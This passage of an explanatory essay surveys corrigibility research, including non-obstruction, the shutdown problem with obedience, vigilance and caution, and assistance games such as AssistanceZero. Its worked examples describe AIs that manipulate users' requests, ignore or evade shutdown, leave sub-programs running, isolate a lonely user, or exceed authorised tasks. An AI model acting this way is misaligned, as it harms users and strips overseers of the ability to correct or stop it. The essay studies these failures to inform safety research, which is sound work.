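| AI only helps with the planting | 10.1 | 4 | 7.05 | Yes |
| AI mentions the small lawn | 9.9 | 9 | 9.45 | Only with a margin |
| AI suggests a larger lawn | 9 | 10 | 9.5 | Not with a 2 per cent margin |

In Collman's example, the AI's suggestion works 99 per cent as well for the first goal (9.9 instead of 10), while the current plan works only 40 per cent as well for the second (4 out of 10). The garden and the other payoffs are only illustrative. The strict condition permits an AI that adds 0.1 to one goal but forbids one that adds 5 to the other, because the second would make a vegetable grower lose 0.1. Collman thought it risky to prefer a gain of 1 on a single goal to an option that loses 1 on that goal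 but gains 10 on all the others.

He also worried about when the AI would act. If the owner later notices that a lawn would be better, they could then switch the AI off and make one, so an AI that is non-obstructive throughout would have to let them. An AI trying to protect the full harvest could avoid this by fixing every bed in concrete before the owner thinks of a lawn. Non-obstruction doesn't require the AI to do this, since doing nothing also satisfies the condition, but it does allow it, even though it forbids the useful warning.

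Turner agreed that the condition locks in whatever is already easy and that designers should aim higher. He disagreed about the uneven curve because he expected people in a world of many agents to find reasonable ways to pursue most goals, even though each person will be better at some things than others. One reason was strategy-stealing, the idea that people with one goal can copy the methods of gaining influence that work for people with another. He said his view of non-obstruction didn't depend on this point.

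Collman replied that people can do their best and still fail catastrophically. If we could assume that they pursue every goal well, he wrote, there would be no alignment problem. Another commenter suggested that such failures might affect all goals alike and leave the curve flat, but Collman saw no reason why every mistake should be equally damaging. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the garden example requires only two goals that the owner cannot yet tell apart, and the rest of the curve could be flat.

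Turner and Collman agreed that the problem was real and that a small margin would deal with the likely cases. They considered requiring the AI to preserve at least 98 per cent of the attainable utility for each goal. The small lawn would pass because it preserves 99 per cent of the vegetable grower's payoff, but the larger lawn would still fail, at 90 per cent. An AI that persuades people to think for a few thousand years before settling on a goal would also pass, since Collman guessed that this would reduce attainable utility by less than 2 per cent. He had no general way to work out the right margin, though he thought that needing one of 80 per cent would be a sign that something strange was going on.

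He also considered dropping the rule and maximising the total over $S$, which would choose the larger lawn. He later decided that this missed the point, because it looks nothing like corrigibility. An AI that maximises a total may sacrifice one person's goal for the others, and people want to be able to correct an AI partly to prevent this.

### How well the human pursues a goal

The human's mistakes count on both sides of the inequality, but the human's skill still decides which AI policies pass. Consider the AI in the pancakes game that offers the full menu, and suppose one human always picks the best dish on offer, a second picks the worst one time in ten, and a third always picks the worst. The payoffs with the AI off and on are:

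| Human | Pancake lover | Donut lover | Dog lover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best | 6 off, 10 on | 10 off, 10 on | 10 off, 10 on |
| Picks the worst one time in ten | 5.6 off, 9.2 on | 9.4 off, 9.0 on | 9.4 off, 9.0 on |
| Always picks the worst | 2 off, 2 on | 4 off, 0 on | 4 off, 0 on |

Even occasional mistakes by the human make the menu obstructive, because a donut lover who makes one used to end up with dogs, worth 4, but can now end up with pancakes, worth 0. If the human always picks the worst dish, the AI should not offer a choice. It can pick donuts whatever the human's goal, which is worth 6, 10 and 4 under the three goals and leaves the human no worse off under any of them.

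Turner expected that giving people more power and then letting them take over would tend to be good, unless they are more anti-rational than rational. In this game, if the three goals are equally likely and every mistake means picking the worst dish, the menu raises the average payoff when the human chooses correctly more than two-thirds of the time. That threshold depends on how bad the worst dish is.

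Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the AI cannot tell from behaviour alone which kind of human it is dealing with. Someone who picks donuts over dogs may be a donut lover choosing well or a dog lover choosing badly. The full menu is harmless to the donut lover, but the dog lover loses 4 points with it, so the AI has to assume something about human skill to judge whether the menu is safe.

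It is dangerous for an AI to overestimate people's skill. Collman noted that such an AI could put them in a position where they do very well if they act perfectly and are ruined otherwise, and still conclude that it is non-obstructive. Turner had given the example of an AI that hands over a lot of money and shuts itself off, which helps someone with goal $P$ and also someone with the opposite goal $-P$. Collman answered with a case in which the person who wants $-P$ uses a program with a bug. The program takes an absolute value by mistake and so pursues $P$, and having more money lets it pursue $P$ further.

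Turner agreed that people can defeat themselves, but repeated that he wasn't proposing a rule for an AI to follow. He compared non-obstruction to Kepler's laws, which help us understand how planets move but aren't a method for getting to the moon. The bug is therefore a stronger objection to training an AI on the inequality than to the definition, which uses people's actual skill.

### When the AI changes what the human does

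An AI can also interfere with the human's pursuit of a goal. In Turner's shoe example, the customers all buy blue shoes after asking an AI for help, whatever they wanted at first. He considered a policy manipulative if it reliably steers people into a certain kind of action and would have done so even if their preferences had been different. If $a$ is what the human does, then in the clearest case

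$$\Pr(a \mid \mathrm{pol}(P), \pi^{AI})$$

is the same for every $P$ in $S$. One sale of blue shoes can't show whether this is true. We would have to know what the same customer would have bought if they had wanted red ones.

Taken literally, this test also flags some honest advice. If a robot truthfully warns that a bridge has collapsed, every driver takes the ferry, wherever they want to go. But the warning helps the drivers, whereas the shoe advice hurts anyone who wanted red shoes. Non-obstruction distinguishes the two cases by their effect on attainable utility. Turner preferred this indirect way of dealing with manipulation and suspected that trying to define "unwanted manipulation" was the wrong approach.

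We could instead compare the values people end up with to the values they would have had without the AI. But people writing about a later corrigibility proposal noticed that an AI that kept this difference small would avoid even discussing the history of philosophy, because someone might change their mind, even in a way they would welcome. The AI also couldn't protect people from manipulation by others, since doing so would change the values they ended up with.

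Harmful manipulation is hard to rule out without knowing what people value. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) imagined a valet whose ageing employer, a billionaire, asks for the family photo albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by putting a few flattering photos of one grandnephew on top. A representative selection seems fairer, but it isn't clear what it should represent. The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that the billionaire also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. The valet has to decide whether to coax him, and whether to choose photos with flattery in mind if he doesn't admit it.

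Banning particular methods, such as threats and lies, would help, but Armstrong argued that it isn't enough. A sufficiently persuasive AI might use an enjoyable hour of conversation to bring someone to the same decision that threats or lies would. We would then have to judge the AI by comparing what it led the person to do or believe with an ideal result, and working out that ideal requires most of the knowledge of human values that corrigibility was supposed to make unnecessary. The AI would not need to know everything, because it could aim for a range of acceptable results, or learn that a person should value whatever is in a certain safe without knowing what that is.

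Turner thought his condition explained Armstrong's point. To avoid lowering the attainable utility of any goal in $S$, an AI that talks to people has to know which kinds of persuasion are good for people with each goal. He still hoped for designs with little incentive to manipulate anyone, and thought AIs that give people more power would often have this property.

Paul Christiano, who had used corrigibility in his own alignment plans, preferred to ask about the AI's purpose. If an AI says that it is talking to him in order to make him believe something, he can tell it to stop. Lying about this would be a much more blatant failure, and the AI would have to keep its story consistent under further questions. Armstrong replied that truthful answers can mislead. The valet could truthfully say that he is helping his employer write the will to the best of his abilities. Another commenter, Wei Dai,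 described an AI that honestly offers to discuss moral philosophy but gives too much weight to some kinds of argument. The user could question it at length, get honest answers, and still come away with the wrong values.

An AI may also manipulate people while leaving them better off overall. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer and manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. Even a vigilant human, who asks for shutdown whenever continuing looks worse, would let this AI continue. Non-obstruction doesn't rule this out either if the cure outweighs the manipulation for every goal in $S$.

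### When there is no stable goal

Sometimes no single payoff function describes the human. Armstrong's billionaire may be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but his picture of himself at that age is badly wrong. The valet could serve the man as he is now, as he was, or as he remembers himself. If the billionaire instead wants to give the money to charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, whatever the valet teaches him will help form his goal.

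In the discussion, Wei Dai asked which version of the user an AI should answer to. Christiano chose the current one, since an AI that keeps listening to the current user can keep correcting its mistakes. Wei Dai replied that the AI can change the current user, so small errors about how people want their values to develop could build up with nothing to correct them. Christiano agreed that this was an open question but considered it a lower priority than making AI corrigible at all.

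If $S$ contains a payoff function for each version of the billionaire, each $V_P$ describes someone who pursues $P$ from start to finish. A man with violent mood swings doesn't behave like any of these people, so an AI can be non-obstructive for every version and still be a disaster for him. Some preferences don't fit any payoff function. If someone prefers pancakes to donuts, donuts to dogs and dogs to pancakes, no three numbers can represent that order, so there is no $V_P$ to compare.

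Turner recognised that his condition may become incoherent when people don't have payoff functions. He thought that alignment might then have to rely on what the AI is trying to do. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, already preferred to think about alignment in terms of intent, because an AI that is trying to help should make people's lives better. Non-obstruction only requires that the AI not make them worse, and a rock meets that requirement. Shah also valued intent because it might carry over to environments that nobody had analysed.

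Turner agreed that an AI that wants to help is better than one that only stays out of the way, and said that his original proposal had allowed for this. He disagreed when Shah said the same of a corrigible AI, because it can still act too fast for anyone to correct it. Shah answered that slower systems usually do actual good, and pointed to a proof that in one model of misalignment, some human strategy is certain to raise utility if the AI is both correctable and slow. Turner found the result suggestive, but expected any general version to need more assumptions, perhaps about the human's intelligence and the set of goals that the AI must not obstruct.

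## Obedience, vigilance and caution

Turner expected that any general link between correcting an AI and keeping the human's goals attainable would need extra assumptions. Carey and Everitt identified those assumptions for the simplest correction, an instruction to shut down. In that case, non-obstruction depends on whether the AI obeys and whether the human asks it to shut down at the right times.

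### The shutdown problem

Their model, the shutdown problem, has five steps:

1. The AI takes a first decision, $D_1$, before the human has any say.
2. The human makes a request, $H$. A request to shut down is $H=0$, and $H=1$ lets the AI continue.
3. The AI takes a second decision, $D_2$, which can depend on the request.
4. The AI either shuts down ($S=0$) or keeps running ($S=1$).
5. The human receives a utility $U$, where 0 is the value of a neutral outcome.

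Steps 3 and 4 are separate because an AI may decide to stop but fail to do so. If it used its first decision to set up other programs that carry on its work, then $S$ stays at 1 until those programs stop too. The human may also be able to force a shutdown, in which case $S=0$ whatever the AI decides.

Real interactions involve more than two decisions, but we can apply the model to any moment in them by treating the AI's current decision as $D_2$ and everything it did earlier as $D_1$.

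Carey and Everitt's running example is a very capable chatbot, trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Half of its users value the conversation ($L=1$) and half don't ($L=0$). If the conversation continues, it is worth 1 to a user who values it and −1 to a user who doesn't. If it ends, it is worth 0 to either. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user ($M=1$) or not ($M=0$). Manipulation flips the request, so that people who want to leave ask to stay and people who want to stay ask to leave. The chatbot then decides whether to keep running. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, writes this as

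$$H = M \oplus L, \qquad S = O, \qquad U = S(2L-1),$$

where $O$ is the chatbot's second decision and $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

A chatbot that doesn't manipulate users and does what they ask has an expected utility of 1/2, because users who value the conversation get 1 and the others leave with 0. A chatbot that manipulates every user into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then does the opposite of what they ask, also has an expected utility of 1/2. Users who want to leave ask to stay, and the chatbot ends the conversation, while users who want to stay ask to leave, and it carries on. Given their present goals, users therefore have no reason to prefer one chatbot to the other.

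### Three properties

An AI with policy $\pi$ is obedient if it always shuts down when the human asks:

$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1.$$

The expression $\mathrm{do}(H=0)$, from the mathematics of causation, means that we set the request to "shut down" by hand, whatever the human would otherwise have said. Obedience therefore covers situations in which nobody would normally ask. Suppose that everyone enjoys talking to a chatbot whose exit command doesn't work. It has never disobeyed anyone, because nobody has tried to leave, but it is not obedient. We can't take obedience for granted in current systems. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI released a successor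 nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Obedience is no use if the human doesn't ask. Let $i$ stand for the information the human has when making the request, and let $U_{S=0}$ be the utility they would get if the AI shut down at that point, with everything it had already done left in place. The human is vigilant if

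$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid i] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid i] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0.$$

A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever it would be better for them than what the AI is going to do. They may also ask when they don't need to. Someone who knows nothing about the AI can be vigilant by always asking, and better information lets them be vigilant with fewer requests. Suppose a user thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a conversation will be worth 1 and a 60 per cent chance that it will be worth −1. The expected value is −0.2, so a vigilant user leaves and gets 0. If they could tell in advance which conversations were worth having, they would average 0.4.

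Caution concerns what the AI does before the request. An AI is cautious if shutting it down would leave the human no worse off, on average, than the neutral level:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0.$$

In a comment on Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), Carey gave the example of an AI that juggles dynamite. It might stop as soon as someone tells it to, but the dynamite would still fall.

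Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. This depends on both the AI and the particular human, so the same AI can be shutdown instructable with an attentive user but not with a distracted one.

Every version of the chatbot is cautious, because a conversation that ends is worth 0. The other two properties depend on the policy:

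| Chatbot's policy | User values the chat | User doesn't | Expected utility | Obedient? | User vigilant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate and obey | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | Yes | No |
| Respect and invert | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | No | Yes |
| Manipulate and invert | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | No | Yes |

The user in the bottom row counts as vigilant even though the chatbot has tricked them into asking for the opposite of what they want. The definition of vigilance compares shutdown with what the AI will actually do. A user who fails to ask for shutdown therefore still counts as vigilant if the AI is about to shut down anyway, and the manipulate-and-invert chatbot fails only on obedience.

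### Why the three together protect the human

If an AI is shutdown instructable, the human's expected utility is at least zero. To see why, consider the situations the human might be in when they make the request. If they ask for shutdown, an obedient AI shuts down, and they get exactly the value of shutdown. If they don't ask, vigilance means that what the AI is going to do is at least as good for them as shutdown, given what they know. In every situation, then,

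$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid i] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid i].$$

Averaging over all the situations and then using caution gives

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0.$$

The proof makes no assumptions about what the AI is trying to achieve or how it works. It requires the human to ask for shutdown when they should, but not to be rational in general.

The guarantee is modest, though. An AI that always shuts down immediately is useless, but it satisfies all three conditions as long as shutting down does no harm. The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose that, as far as the human can tell, letting an AI continue has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 1 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −5. The expected value is 0.4, so a vigilant human lets it continue, even though one time in ten the result is worth −5. Carey and Everitt assume that $U$ already reflects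 any dislike of risk, so someone who dreads the bad outcome more than this should give it a value below −5.

Shutdown instructability covers most of what Soares and colleagues wanted from a corrigible AI. Obedience covers their demand that the AI let people turn it off. Because $S=0$ requires the AI's other programs to stop too, obedience covers the demands that the off switch keep working and that any systems the AI builds respond to it. Shutdown instructability covers manipulation less fully. An AI that ensures vigilance can't use threats or lies to avoid a shutdown that the human needs, but it can still influence the human's mood, or their instructions about other matters. It could even manipulate someone into being vigilant, if it did enough good to make up for the harm.

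Carey argued that vigilance is nevertheless a better target than the absence of manipulation. Even if a chatbot has never tried to influence its user, the user may fall asleep, misunderstand what it is doing or not know enough to object. Anyone who relies on non-manipulation alone therefore has to show that an unmanipulated human will ask for shutdown in time.

### When the human changes their mind

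So far the human has had one utility function. Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction lets it change, along with the way the human decides what to request, and requires that after each change on a list,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}].$$

The preprint of their paper has a strict inequality here, even though it describes the condition as "weakly" outperforming shutdown. Carey's thesis, which includes the paper as a chapter, has $\ge$, which their main theorem needs. An AI that always shuts down is obedient, and its user is vigilant because there is never anything to object to. But it does exactly as well as shutdown, so it would count as obstructive under the strict inequality.

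Turner's original baseline was leaving the AI off, whereas this one, $U_{S=0}$, keeps the effects of the AI's first decision. In the pancakes game, an AI that drives away all the dogs and then obeys every request to stop would pass this test, since stopping it doesn't bring the dogs back.

The theorem also needs a limit on how the human may change. For example, someone who disliked a chatbot might be quick to leave it, but pay less attention after coming to like it. Carey and Everitt consider only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that if the human was vigilant before the change, they are still vigilant after it. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all changes of goal and behaviour that preserve vigilance.

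One direction follows from the earlier proof, which used only obedience and vigilance to show that the human does at least as well as with shutdown. Both still hold under the new goal, so the result does too. The human is still vigilant because we consider only goal changes that preserve vigilance. The AI is still obedient because obedience depends on what it does when we set the request to "shut down", not on why the human might ask or how much they care.

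For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take a policy that lacks one of the two properties and construct a goal that the policy obstructs. Suppose vigilance sometimes lapses. The new goal is the same as the old one, except that it assigns a loss, $-\alpha$, whenever the AI keeps running in a situation where the human should have stopped it. The human behaves as before and is vigilant just as often. The value of shutdown is also unchanged, but the expected utility with the AI running falls without limit as $\alpha$ grows.

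Suppose a user has a thousand conversations with the respect-and-obey chatbot. In 500 of them, the user values the conversation and gets 1. In 499, the user doesn't value it, leaves and gets 0. In the last one, the user wants to leave but falls asleep before asking, and gets −1. The average is (500 − 1)/1000 = 0.499, which is better than the 0 that shutdown would give. A second hypothetical user has the same tastes, except that they would get −1,000 if the chatbot kept running while they slept. Their average is (500 − 1000)/1000 = −0.5, so the chatbot obstructs them. A large enough loss has the same effect however rarely the user falls asleep before asking to leave.

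If the AI is disobedient, there is some situation in which it might keep running after a request to stop. Carey and Everitt change the human's behaviour so that the human makes the request in that situation, and change the goal so that ignoring the request carries a penalty of $\alpha$. Asking for shutdown always counts as vigilant, so the human remains vigilant, and a large enough $\alpha$ again makes the policy obstructive. Obedience therefore has to cover requests that the human would not normally make but might make after changing their mind.

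The researcher Michael Dennis suggested, in a comment on Turner's proposal, that corrigibility might be the only way for an AI to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt think their theorem partly confirms this. But the theorem requires the AI to respect a very large set of goals, including any made by adding a penalty for being ignored. Turner wanted to leave silly goals out of the set. The AI that hides and does nothing ignores every request to shut down, but it obstructs only people who mind being ignored by an AI they can't find. If the set contains no such goal, the AI can be disobedient without being obstructive.

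The effect of a rare lapse also depends on $\alpha$ having no limit. If no goal in the set counts any single conversation as worse than −10, the sleeping user lowers the average only to (500 − 10)/1000 = 0.49, and the chatbot still beats shutdown. With bounded losses, a small chance of a lapse does little damage. Carey and Everitt describe vigilance with probability one as a strict requirement and leave the question of how close to one is safe enough to future work. A human who is nearly always vigilant may be enough for goals with moderate stakes, but the unbounded version is more accurate for goals under which one mistake could be catastrophic.

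The restriction to changes that preserve vigilance is harder to accept. A user who enjoys every conversation is effortlessly vigilant, because they never need to leave. Suppose they come to find the conversations harmful but carry on out of habit. An obedient chatbot keeps talking, and they get −1 each time instead of 0. The theorem doesn't cover this user, because the change made them less vigilant. It also doesn't cover people whose goals change without their noticing, who are among those who most need protection from an AI that only follows requests.

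### An AI that guesses right

Shutdown instructability requires the human to keep watching the AI, which isn't always practical. An AI could instead work out for itself when it ought to stop. Carey and Everitt call it shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever the human needs it to:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid i] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid i] \;\Rightarrow\; P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid i)=1.$$

This is the condition for vigilance, except that the AI has to shut down, whereas vigilance only required the human to ask it to. Every shutdown instructable AI is also shutdown aligned. If an AI is shutdown aligned and cautious, the human's expected utility is at least zero, by almost the same proof as before.

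The manipulate-and-invert chatbot is shutdown aligned. Its manipulation flips every request, so it can infer exactly what each user wants, and it always stops when it should. But it obstructs users who come to care only about being obeyed. It gives them −1, while a chatbot that always shut down would give them 0 on average, because it would obey the half who ask to leave, who get 1, and disobey the half who ask to stay, who get −1. The theorem covers this change in what users care about, because they make the same requests as before and are still vigilant. A chatbot that respected and obeyed them would give them 1.

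Testing a chatbot on a goal that is about obedience itself reveals a real weakness, even though the test might seem unfair. The manipulate-and-invert chatbot gets good results only while its model of the user is right, and the user has no way to correct that model. For example, a user who used to enjoy the conversations may now want to leave. If the chatbot still treats a request to leave as a sign that the user wants to stay, asking again won't help.

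Under some conditions, an AI can't go on guessing right unless it also obeys. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown aligned policy ensures vigilance and obeys every request the human actually makes if it meets four conditions:

- The AI does not shut down in every case.
- Its second decision settles whether it shuts down.
- It is uncertain about the human's values. If the human asks for shutdown, or fails to ask when they should, then as far as the AI can tell, shutdown might be the better option.
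- It is cautious.

Suppose a user asks an AI to stop, and it keeps running even though it can't know the user's goal and so can't rule out that shutdown is better. In some of these cases shutdown is better, so the AI sometimes keeps running when it should stop, which a shutdown aligned AI never does. When an AI can't tell what goal lies behind a request to stop, the only safe response is to comply.

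The printed formula for the uncertainty condition is stronger than this description. If there is any chance of a request or a lapse, the formula requires the AI to be in doubt after every possible observation, including an honest request to continue. But an AI that continued in that case would sometimes be running when it should have stopped, so it would not be shutdown aligned either. Read literally, the theorem covers only cases in which the human never asks for shutdown, so the description in words is more useful.

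Even in that version, the result guarantees less than full obedience. The AI has to follow requests the human makes with their present goal, but it may ignore a request they would make only after changing their mind. The guarantee also holds only while the AI is uncertain about the human's goal. The manipulate-and-invert chatbot doesn't meet this condition, because when a manipulated user asks to leave, it knows that they want to stay. As an AI learns more about a person, it has less reason to treat their requests as evidence of their goal. The off-switch game models the same effect from the AI's side.

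### Making itself indispensable

An AI can obey every request and keep the human vigilant and still leave them worse off. Suppose a chatbot uses its first decision to persuade a lonely user to drop their remaining friends. Talking to it is now worth −2, since the user misses their friends, but shutting it down would leave them with nobody to talk to, which is worth −10. The user is vigilant, because they understand this and don't ask for shutdown when −2 is better than −10. The chatbot is obedient, because it would shut down if they asked. It is also non-obstructive, because the user does better with it running than without it. But their utility is −2, and it would have been 0 if they had stopped using the chatbot before it said anything about their friends.

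Only caution rules this out. The chatbot isn't cautious, because shutting it down would leave the user at −10, well below neutral. Obedience and vigilance don't rule it out, because both concern the choice between continuing and stopping, and the chatbot has already made stopping terrible by the time the user faces that choice.

All of this can happen without the AI intending it, as in the hospital that relies on an AI for every prescription. A cautious AI that runs an electricity network has to keep a way to hand it back without a blackout. Carey and Everitt think that, ideally, an AI that shuts down should stop influencing the world and return control to its users responsibly. An AI that just stops working might not do that.

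The formula for caution also leaves a gap, because it averages over everyone the AI might be dealing with. If shutdown is worth 3 to nine people in ten and −20 to the tenth, the average is 0.7, so the AI counts as cautious even though the tenth person would still be trapped.

### What the AI would have to know

Of the three properties, only obedience is defined without reference to the human's utility function. To check for vigilance or caution, we need to know what continuing and stopping are worth to the human, which nobody can write down. A designer who had the utility function could simply build an AI that maximised it, and instructions would be mostly unnecessary. Checking these two properties is therefore circular, because it requires the correct utility function, while a corrigible AI is meant to protect people when its designers have got that function wrong. Carey and Everitt acknowledge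 this circularity, and they discuss whether it makes one of their algorithms, which takes the three properties as constraints, infeasible.

An AI can have all three properties without calculating anybody's utility, though. The respect-and-obey chatbot leaves its users alone and does what they ask without working out what they value, which works because they know whether they want to leave. The vigilant human doesn't have to write down a utility function either, because they only have to notice that stopping would be better. The circularity is therefore a bigger problem for designers who want to prove that an AI is safe, or to train it on the definitions, than for the person using it.

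It is hard to check whether a user is vigilant, even with plenty of data. A user who never asks to leave may be content or may have stopped paying attention, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that a designer cannot tell which from behaviour alone, without assumptions about how the user makes decisions. If the designer assumes that silent users are content, the check will count all of them as vigilant, including any who have stopped paying attention.

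Carey and Everitt suggest ways to approximate vigilance without the full utility function. Developers could have AI advisers debate the merits of a plan in front of the human, train the AI to explain the consequences of what it proposes, and inspect its internal workings for signs of lying. These methods inform the human, who can then judge the plan. To encourage caution, developers could penalise actions with large or irreversible effects. Neither approach is certain to work, and Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short in some cases.

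One difficulty with obedience is that someone has to define what counts as shutting down. Pulling the plug is enough for a simple machine, but an AI that has hired contractors, copied itself to other computers or handed its work to other programs can go silent while its projects continue. Soares and colleagues had already pointed out that shutdown needs a definition, but few researchers had worked on one when Carey and Everitt wrote. If $S$ is defined too narrowly, an AI could satisfy the formula for obedience even though its projects continue after the human presses the button.

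## Assistance games and the off-switch

Obedience, vigilance and caution describe how an AI and its user behave, but don't explain why an AI would behave that way. An AI that maximises a fixed payoff function of its own usually has a reason to avoid shutdown. In an assistance game, the AI instead tries to maximise the human's payoff function without knowing what it is, so it has to attend to the human to do well.

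Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a parameter $\theta$, which fixes the payoff function. Both players know how likely each $\theta$ is.
2. The human sees $\theta$, but the AI doesn't.
3. At every step, both players see the state of the world $s$ and choose their actions, $a^H$ and $a^R$.
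4. Both receive the same payoff, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, see what the other did, and move on to the next state.

The payoff counts towards the AI's objective, but the AI doesn't get to read the number. Its policy can therefore depend only on the history of states and actions, while the human's policy can also depend on $\theta$. A pair of policies is worth

$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big],$$

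where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later payoffs count. If we hold the human policy function fixed, $J$ is the human's attainable utility averaged over all the goals, with the AI's prior beliefs as the weights. An AI that maximises an average may accept a loss on an unlikely goal, which non-obstruction would forbid.

In an assistance game, if a person's behavior in the morning shows that they want coffee, the AI wants them to have it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that copied the person's goal would instead want coffee for itself.

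### Preparing first and deciding later

The dinner game becomes an assistance game once the robot has beliefs about what its owner wants. Suppose it considers soup, curry and a roast equally likely, and the owner now dislikes waiting. Dinner then loses 2 points if the robot starts from nothing at six, and 1 point if the vegetables are ready.

| Robot's policy | Owner wants soup | Owner wants curry | Owner wants a roast | Average |
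|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make soup at five | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Make curry at five | 6 | 10 | 4 | 6.67 |
| Make a roast at five | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5.67 |
| Do nothing, then cook the dish the owner names | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Chop vegetables, then cook the dish the owner names | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The robot's best policy is to start with work that helps whichever dish the owner wants, leave the choice of dish open, and then follow the owner's request. It keeps options open and listens without having to be programmed to do either, because the owner's answer is worth more than the time the robot could save by guessing.

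The robot would guess instead of waiting if it had different beliefs. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the owner wants soup and a 5 per cent chance of each of the other dishes, making soup at five is worth 9.25 on average, while waiting is still worth 9. It therefore makes soup, even if the owner wants a roast.

The human can also adapt to the AI. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, where every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the human's choice gives the robot no information about $\theta$, the robot should make 50 of each, which is worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is. The robot can do better if the human first makes two of whichever kind they prefer. If the human makes two paperclips, $\theta$ must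 be above 0.5 and averages 0.75, so 90 more paperclips are worth 67.5 on average.

But suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the human, and the robot then makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that they value both kinds about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

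Most methods for learning from demonstrations assume that the human does what is best at the time. In the range around 0.5, that assumption leads the robot to the wrong conclusion or prevents the human from correcting it. The best pair of policies also has a weakness, which is that the two players must agree on what each move means. Someone who makes one of each because they enjoy variety would send the wrong signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow a set policy, but suggest that the solution might help train people as teachers.

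### Solving larger games

Solving the game for three possible dinners takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but the work grows quickly in larger games. In general, finding the best policies for two cooperating players with different information is very hard. Assistance games are easier because $\theta$ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that we can treat the pair as a single decision-maker who only needs to track the state of the world and the AI's beliefs about $\theta$. That decision-maker still has to choose a rule telling the human what to do under every goal, and even with two actions and 20 goals, there are about a million such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the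 human already knows everything relevant. The method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational.

Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that if we fix the human's policy in an assistance game, finding the AI's policy is an ordinary problem of planning with hidden information. Until recently, though, researchers had solved these games only in small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible goals, such as getting lemons or gemstones.

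*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of possible goals from about ten to more than $10^{400}$. The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The human knows which house to build, and the AI has to help without seeing the plan. Both get 1 point for each block that either of them places or removes correctly, and lose 1 point for each mistake.

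A standard learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most blocks the AI placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted the training, it contributed only about 7 per cent of the house. One adjustment rewarded the AI only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the AI might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. With a shared reward, the AI would gain nothing by this, because it gets the same points when the human places them.

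In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which house the human wants and what they will do next, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to simulate possible moves and choose one. Working with a simulated human, the AI built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the number of actions the human took from 245 to 179. An AI trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3 per cent.

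Real players also needed significantly fewer actions than they did alone. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. Once a player had outlined the foundation, the AI dug it out, a task that requires little knowledge of the rest of the house. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the rest.

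This is good evidence that an AI can solve an assistance game with a huge number of goals, but weaker evidence about human control. The test houses were new to the AI but came from the same collection as its training houses, so its prior was about right. The simulated human was built from recordings of just five people and a planning algorithm. Removing a misplaced block also takes only one action, whereas the hardest cases for human control involve irreversible actions.

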